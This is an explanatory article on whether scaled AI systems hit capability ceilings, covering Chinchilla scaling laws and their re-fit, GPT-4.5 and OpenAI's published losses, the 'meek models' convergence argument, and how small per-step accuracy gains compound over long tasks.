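# Capability ceilings of scaled AI systems, and how quickly earlier models are overtaken

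## What is being scaled, and what would count as a ceiling?

Scaling means improving an artificial intelligence (AI) system by using more parameters, training data or computation instead of a new design. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, larger training runs account for most of the past decade's advances in AI capabilities, including those of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Experts disagree about how long this can continue. Some expect gains from current training methods to level off, or energy and good data to run short, while others expect progress to speed up once AI systems do more of the research. "Ceiling" can mean at least four things in this debate, and telling them apart requires some background on how developers build these systems and how researchers measure them.

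### How a large language model is made

A large language model is a neural network, which is made up of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. Almost all current models use a design called the transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers with information from the most relevant other tokens. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is, which affects what the architecture can compute, as discussed below.

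Training begins with pre-training, in which the network learns from up to trillions of examples to predict the next token of text. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average prediction error, called the loss. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers create reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, mainly through RL on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

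Developers can therefore spend more computation in three places. The oldest is pre-training. Developers measure its compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year.

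RL compute started from a much lower base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of that model's pre-training compute. It also cites a more than tenfold increase in RL compute between OpenAI's successive reasoning models o1 and o3. Tenfold increases are easy while RL's share is that small, but two of them from R1-Zero's level would bring RL to 3.75 times the compute used for pre-training.

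Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, either to reason for longer or to make many attempts at the same problem. It improves results without changing the weights, but it adds to the cost of answering every question.

AI systems also improve through better algorithms. According to a 2024 estimate, these have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year, so a rising score does not by itself show that scaling caused the improvement.

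### How progress is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and rules for retrying. The same model can score much higher in one harness than in another. A frontier model is one at or near the best measured performance at a given date. Once frontier models all score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers then say it has saturated and move on to a harder one.

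That habit makes comparing models across several years difficult, because a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through models that were tested on several of them. Suppose an older model was tested on P and Q, and a newer one on Q and R. Their scores on Q show how far apart the two models are. Given that distance, the scores on P and R show how much harder R is than P, although no model was tested on both.

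The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, applies the idea to 41 benchmarks at once. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D on the same scale and a slope α. A statistical fit finds the values that best reproduce the known scores through the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope measures how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

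The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It compares the index to Elo ratings in chess and says there is no maximum achievable ECI. The lack of a maximum is a property of the scale, though, and placing a model high on it still requires tests that the model partly fails, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The index also assumes that one number can summarise a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it bears on the separate question of whether a general factor lies behind all the scores.

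### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Returns diminish when each further unit of input improves performance less than the one before, but improvement may still go on forever. A capability ceiling is a level of performance that cannot be exceeded by adding more of some stated input, so claiming that one exists is a stronger claim than saying that returns diminish.

Two invented series illustrate the difference. Each gives a score for compute C on a scale with no maximum. The first is logarithmic, 25 + 5 × log₂(C), so every doubling of compute adds five points. The second, 80 / (1 + (8/C)^0.36), is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute and approaches 80 without reaching it.

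| Compute | Logarithm | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 8 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 16 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 32 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| 64 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| 256 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| 1,024 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| 32,768 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

Both columns show diminishing returns from the start. One extra unit of compute adds about five points at the top of the table, while going from 50 to 55 in the logarithm column takes 32 extra units. Only the S-curve has a ceiling. Yet up to 64 units the columns never differ by more than 0.7 points, which ordinary measurement noise would hide. They are this close because, when plotted against the logarithm of compute, the logarithmic formula is a straight line and the middle of the S-curve is almost straight. Someone with only the first seven rows could choose either formula, and the wrong one would be off by 24 points in the last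 row.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in real training runs, described in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained an open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, once on mathematics problems alone and once on mathematics plus some coding problems. They fitted both a logarithm and an S-curve to the first 200 training steps, and the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. They then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice the compute covered by the fit. The mathematics run stayed closer to the logarithm, while the mixed run flattened on several benchmarks and on the benchmark average, much as the S-curve predicted.

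The result is better evidence about curve-fitting than about where RL reaches its ceiling. A doubling of compute is a short extension (one row in the upper part of the table), and there were only two runs. The scores were also percentages, which can't exceed 100, so even the mathematics run must eventually stop following a logarithmic curve.

### Four meanings of "ceiling"

When scores stop rising, any of the meanings of "ceiling" below could apply. They differ in which input has stopped helping and in what further evidence would show it.

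**Benchmark ceilings.** A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and Ho and colleagues point out that it may level off lower because the benchmark contains errors. Near 100%, large differences in capability barely change the score. On ARC-AGI, Epoch AI expects a model at ECI 140 to score 25% and a model at 150 to score 72%. The same formula gives about 99.4% at 170 and 99.9% at 180. Both gaps are ten ECI points, half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but the second raises the expected score by only about half a percentage point. If models with similar scores separate on a harder test, the flat scores came from the benchmark. If scores level off well below 100%, someone also has to check the questions and answer key for errors.

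**The asymptote of one training method.** Khatri and colleagues fitted S-curves to RL runs in which a model with 8 billion parameters solved mathematics problems. Each curve approaches an asymptote, A, which is the share of held-out problems the model would solve if training with the same recipe continued without limit. For one recipe, A was 0.52. The program that generated the model's attempts and the one that trained on them computed slightly different token probabilities, and RL is very sensitive to such differences. When the researchers had both programs calculate the final layer at higher precision, A rose to 0.61. The 0.52 was therefore a ceiling on what more RL compute could achieve with the original recipe.

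Showing such a ceiling takes two steps. The first is to fit the curve to the early part of a run, then keep training to see whether the later results flatten where the curve predicts. Khatri and colleagues did this with their best recipe, and a fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The second is to change the recipe and see whether the asymptote moves. If it does, the ceiling was a property of the method. A logarithm and an S-curve diverge only late in a run, so a value of A from a short run deserves some suspicion.

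Scaling could stop because nobody can or will pay for more compute, even if more compute would still improve capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a frontier training run at about $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If revenue does not follow, companies may cut their spending sharply, which would slow the fivefold annual growth in training compute. The report describes this as a "potential ceiling on capability progress".

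If affordability were the limit, training compute would grow more slowly, but each tenfold increase would still produce as large a gain as before. If spending keeps rising while the gain per tenfold increase shrinks, something other than money is holding progress back. Cheaper chips or more efficient algorithms would also raise an affordability limit, even if budgets stayed the same.

The most demanding claim is that there is **a limit of the architecture**, something transformers cannot compute or learn at any size. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys mathematical results about what they can compute. Because the number of layers is fixed, a transformer can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps in the pass that produces each token, however long the input is. If its numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input, every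 problem it can decide in one pass belongs to the class TC⁰, which consists of the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using "and", "or", "not" and majority gates.

Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) treats this as evidence that transformers of bounded depth and polynomial size cannot solve the problem directly. Making the layers wider is unlikely to help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a fixed-depth transformer would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length, which is impractical.

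All this applies to a single pass through the model. A model that writes out intermediate steps feeds its output back in, so each step lengthens the chain of computation. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that, with a polynomial number of written steps, transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. Here too, a claim about a ceiling has to name the input being scaled, because extra test-time compute lifts this limit and extra width probably does not.

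Only a proof, not a benchmark curve, can establish a limit on computation that holds at every size. The existing proofs assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If the two classes were equal, the network problem would be in TC⁰.

The theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute, but training may never find that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating the formal results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. Evidence for a limit on learning would have to come from experiments. The most convincing evidence would be a task on which transformers do not improve with model size, more data, different RL recipes or longer reasoning, while a different architecture with the same resources succeeds.

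## How much does each tenfold increase in training compute buy?

Diminishing returns are easiest to see in pre-training, because the loss is a smooth measure that researchers can track across models of very different sizes. At every position in a text, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, while a loss of 1.94 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

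### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law, so multiplying a model's parameters by a given factor reduced the loss by about the same proportion whether the model was small or large. Developers responded by building larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues confirmed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that loss falls predictably, but they disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on 1.8 times as many tokens. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

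Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all its models, so when they measured loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run.

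They then tested their conclusion on one large model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took the same compute to train as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Most of that gain came from using the same compute to train a smaller model on more tokens.

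Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but developers now often exceed it on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but that a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. A released model may therefore have a higher loss than was achievable with its training compute.

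### Three tenfold steps

The Chinchilla law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

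For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and 70 billion^0.34 is about 4,868, so the size penalty is 406.4/4,868 = 0.0835. D is 1.4 trillion and 1.4 trillion^0.28 is about 2,517, so the data penalty is 410.7/2,517 = 0.1632. Adding E gives a loss of 1.937.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla. To use ten times as much compute in the recommended way, a developer multiplies both N and D by √10, or about 3.16. Each tenfold increase multiplies the size penalty by 0.676 and the data penalty by 0.724.

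| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 | |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0564 | 0.1182 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0382 | 0.0856 | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.0258 | 0.0620 | 1.778 | 0.036 |

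The last step lowers the loss by half as much as the first and uses a hundred times as much compute, so each unit of compute lowers the loss about 200 times less. Yet every tenfold step removes nearly the same share, about 29%, of the loss still above E, so halving that remainder always takes about a hundred times more compute. The formula has no point at which more compute stops lowering the loss, but each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before.

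It is hard to judge from the number alone whether a 0.05 fall in loss matters, but comparing Gopher with Chinchilla helps. The formula puts Gopher's loss at about 1.993, which is 0.057 above Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU.

### Why the irreducible loss is not an observed ceiling

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they took a chart from the paper, on which each dot was a training run and its colour showed the loss, and converted the colours back into numbers. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. Their best fit was

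L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

The original paper rounded the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program also stopped before reaching the best values, as the original team later confirmed. One warning sign was that the published constants implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to about 20. The new constants also give about 20.

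Under the re-fitted law, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, and three successive tenfold increases in training compute reduce it by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.023. Returns diminish in much the same way as under the published constants, but each reduction is roughly a third smaller because less of the loss is reducible.

The two floors are harder to reconcile. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published law predicts a loss of 1.814 for a model of 700 billion parameters. The re-fit describes runs from the same set of experiments, but according to it, no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.817.

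The two estimates of E can differ this much because nobody measured it. The chart's colour scale goes from 5.00 down to 2.00, so both estimates lie well below the losses of the training runs used to produce them. To estimate E, a researcher assumes a formula that includes it as a constant, then finds the value that best fits the observed losses. Besiroglu and colleagues give their estimate a standard error of 0.03, but that assumes the formula is right. If part of the loss shrinks very slowly with scale, the fit will treat much of it as irreducible.

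Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for an ideal predictor. Some limit must exist, since a reader often can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. But its value depends on the text and how the tokeniser splits it, so 1.69 and 1.82 are estimates for one dataset. Reaching the limit would mean only that a model could not predict that text any better.

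### GPT-4.5 as a test case

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the clearest public example of a company relying mainly on more pre-training. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) described it as the company's largest model and credited its improvements to scaling unsupervised learning, meaning pre-training on unlabelled text. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* contrasted this with the company's other way of scaling, which is to train models to reason before they answer, something GPT-4.5 did not do.

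GPT-4.5's exact training compute is uncertain, but the available accounts suggest about a tenfold increase over GPT-4, or one row of the table above. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts it at ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several computing clusters because no single one was big enough. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for the model, which was 15 and 10 times the price of its existing GPT-4o.

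GPT-4.5 correctly answered 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, more than GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model*. It gave false answers to 37.1% of the questions, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. GPT-4.5 scored 38% there, up from GPT-4o's 30.7%, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 61%.

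To test whether the tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 improved performance as much as scaling laws predict, tmychow used Meta's Llama 3 family, eight models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so better algorithms can explain little of the difference between their benchmark scores, and the trend roughly reflects the effect of compute alone. Extrapolated to ten times GPT-4's compute, the trend predicted a result about as good as GPT-4.5's, or slightly worse. This is decent evidence that pre-training had not stopped working, but weaker evidence that returns were undiminished, because some of the gain probably came from improvements OpenAI made to its data and algorithms in the almost two years between the models.

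GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a new GPT had used less than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale post-training, the stages after pre-training, on a smaller model. Post-training compute was still small enough that multiplying it added little, while another tenfold increase in pre-training would have required an enormous amount. Compute had grown about a hundredfold with each earlier GPT generation, and *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

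OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". That is an outsider's guess, but it fits the scores. OpenAI could get more coding ability per dollar from other methods, which is a good reason to stop scaling pre-training for a while even if there is no sign of a ceiling.

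### OpenAI's published losses

For years, outsiders could judge pre-training at the leading companies only through benchmarks, which also reflect everything done to a model afterwards. This changed when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test material is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

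GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. These losses can't be compared directly with Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than most prose. If the test material were the same, a loss of 0.8 would be far below either estimate of E.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years. GPT-4.5 was the exception, with a loss similar to that of the much later GPT-5.5. From GPT-5.3 onwards the loss fell steeply, and it was still falling with an unreleased internal model. On this reading, GPT-4.5's extra compute lowered its loss, and nearly all the rest of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

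GPT-4's 0.91 was not close to the irreducible loss for this code, since at least one later model has reached 0.76, but the flat stretch could easily have looked like a ceiling at the time. Pachocki attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to AI systems contributing to the work.

However, he does not separate the effects of research from those of compute, and the text of the post gives no compute figure for any model. The losses therefore show that pre-training kept improving, but not how much a tenfold increase in compute contributed. Better algorithms may account for most of the fall in losses.

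Part of the curve's shape may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens cover more text on average, each is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even when the model has improved. Without a correction, the change would hide some progress in the period that looks flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact; thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of data.

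Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a common measure and agree on limits they would not cross until they can monitor their models better. Microsoft has already reported a loss of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base, using OpenAI's test set and tokeniser. Other companies use different test sets and tokenisers, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting loss per byte of text to correct for the differences between tokenisers. Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

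Pachocki defends the measure by pointing to the abilities that appeared at each level. GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. He concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would come with which loss, and that written reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. thezvi adds that almost everything about OpenAI's models improved over these years, so the lower loss may not have caused the mathematical results.

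### Could a cheap model catch up?

If each tenfold increase in compute improves a model less than the last, a company that keeps multiplying its budget should see its advantage shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), develops this argument by comparing a leader whose spending grows every year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both start from the same point and follow a Chinchilla-like law, L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155, where L is the model's loss and C is effective compute.

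The meek developer's models still improve, because a dollar buys more compute each year. The paper assumes that each year hardware provides 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as productive. These gains reach every developer, so effective compute grows by a factor of 3.9 a year even on a constant budget. The leader also increases its spending by a factor of about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 14. Over time, both models' losses approach the floor of 1.7, and the difference between them shrinks towards zero.

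Running these assumptions forward gives the following gaps. The last column counts how many tenfold increases in effective compute separate the two models.

| Year | Leader's spending on one run | Gap in loss | Gap in tenfold steps of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.6 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 8.3 |

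The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years. By year 10, the leader spends 340,000 times as much as the meek developer but has less than half the advantage it had at the peak. With the flatter curve that Kaplan's team found, the gap peaks after about ten years but still closes afterward.

As the last row shows, nobody will multiply spending by 3.6 every year for long. A leader that slows down loses its advantage sooner, so this doesn't weaken the argument. The assumption that hardware and algorithms reach everyone is more doubtful, because companies keep their best methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, accepts that this could delay convergence considerably, but notes that the gap would still close eventually as long as some progress is shared. The original paper also assumes that all models learn to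 predict the same fixed body of human text, and it describes the result as uncertain for models trained by RL or on AI-generated data.

The evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens were rapidly catching up with the best models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That comparison holds the price of running a model fixed. When they instead used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap to the best models seemed to be constant or growing, though they call the data inconclusive. The convergence on MMLU-Pro may also partly reflect the benchmark's ceiling.

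The main objection is that a small gap in loss can mean a large gap in ability. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model improves from giving the correct answer a probability of 10% to giving it 99%. The model has learned arithmetic, and its loss on those tokens has fallen by ln(9.9), or about 2.3, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0023. Even the year-15 gap of 0.03 in the table could account for more than ten such skills. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also use arithmetic as an example. Pachocki goes further and expects that, near the floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

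Fogelson and colleagues formalized the objection and proved that whenever a measure of performance has a maximum, the gap between the leader and the meek model eventually closes, because both approach the same limit or level off below it. If the measure has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises by just 7% when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^26 FLOP. An ability that improves by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in compute grows much faster than this. On such a measure, the leader's advantage follows the last column of the table and grows every year, even as the gap in loss vanishes.

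Chess engines may keep getting stronger with more computing power, but a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from using more. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar distinction between two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes within each interval, where the agent's success rate cannot exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish reliably, and task length has no upper limit.

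## How can a small gain in accuracy make the previous model look weak?

The loss is an average over single tokens, but people judge a model by whole answers and finished tasks. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one bad edit can break a program. Small gains on each token or step therefore compound over the length of a task, and a slightly less accurate model can fail most of the time on tasks that its successor completes.

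### From one step to a whole task

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. A model with p = 0.90 answers correctly 35% of the time, a model with p = 0.95 does so 60% of the time, and a model with p = 0.99 does so 90% of the time. Raising accuracy per token from 0.95 to 0.99, a gain of four percentage points, therefore raises accuracy on the whole answer by 30 points.

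Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same reasoning to the length of task a model can finish. They assume that the model completes each step with constant probability p and can't recover from a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then p^n, so the length it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

When p is close to 1, this is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length.

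| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Success on 10 steps | Success on 138 steps | Success on 693 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 90% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0.995 | 138 steps | 95% | 50% | 3% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 99% | 87% | 50% |

On ten-step tasks, the models in the top and bottom rows both look good. On 693-step tasks, the better model succeeds half the time and the weaker one once in a thousand attempts. On 10,000-step tasks, both would fail almost every time and look alike again. How weak an older model appears therefore depends on the tasks people choose. People can give a better model longer tasks that it only just manages, and its predecessor compares worst on those tasks.

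Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of short tasks can give a false impression of slowing progress. If a model starts at 99% accuracy per step, the next three doublings of the task length it can complete require gains of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 percentage points in step accuracy. A chart of step accuracy would therefore flatten even as task length kept doubling.

The formula doesn't show how much more compute it takes to halve the error rate, though. If errors fell in proportion to the reducible part of the Chinchilla loss, each halving would take about a hundred times more compute, or nearly three years of growth at the current fivefold annual rate. A floor under the error rate would matter even more. Because errors compound, task length would level off at 693 steps if one step in a thousand went wrong however large the model.

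### When one mistake leads to another

Errors in real tasks are often not independent, which can help the model. In the ten-token example, where 90% of tokens are correct on average, independent errors leave 35% of answers correct. If all the errors instead fall in a tenth of the answers, because the model can solve all the other questions, 90% of answers are correct. Models can also recover from errors. If a model with a step accuracy of 0.99 repairs nine out of ten errors before they do damage, its effective error rate falls to one in a thousand, and it can complete 693 steps instead of 69, although its accuracy before repairs is unchanged.

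Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, to see how a model's accuracy changes as the task goes on. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any working.

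All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, but most of the smaller ones were already almost perfect on a single step, so a single-step test would not have shown most of the benefit of size.

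Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The growing length of the text might have caused this, or the models might have made more mistakes because the text contained their earlier ones. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors.

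Models with over 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns almost perfectly when the record had no errors, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suspect pre-training is the cause. It teaches a model to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a record full of mistakes plausibly continues with another mistake.

Qwen3's reasoning models did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Their reasoning from earlier turns is also removed from the record, which may help them approach each turn afresh. Removing the history reduced the problem for ordinary models too, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it.

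In a further test, the models received many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If accuracy were the same at every step, Claude Sonnet 4's result would correspond to 99.95% per step and GPT-5's to 99.99%. That difference would be hard to notice on a single addition, but it made GPT-5's longest list five times as long as Claude Sonnet 4's.

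The task is artificial, and a model that can run a program could use one to do the addition. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But they also found that errors led to further errors in three more realistic benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions over many steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

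The effect in the ten-token example also underlies a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They collected many examples, including multi-digit arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance through several increases in compute and then rose steeply.

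Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. For example, five models with per-token accuracies of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would get 0.1%, 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35% of ten-token answers entirely right. On a test of 100 such questions, the weakest two would most likely score zero, and the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

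To test this, Schaeffer's team rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of marking it right or wrong, performance rose smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, occurred under only two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image-processing networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

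This is a strong argument against treating every jump as a sudden change inside the model. The jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is usually no more useful than a sum with three wrong digits. Someone who needs the exact answer goes from a model that almost never works to one that often does.

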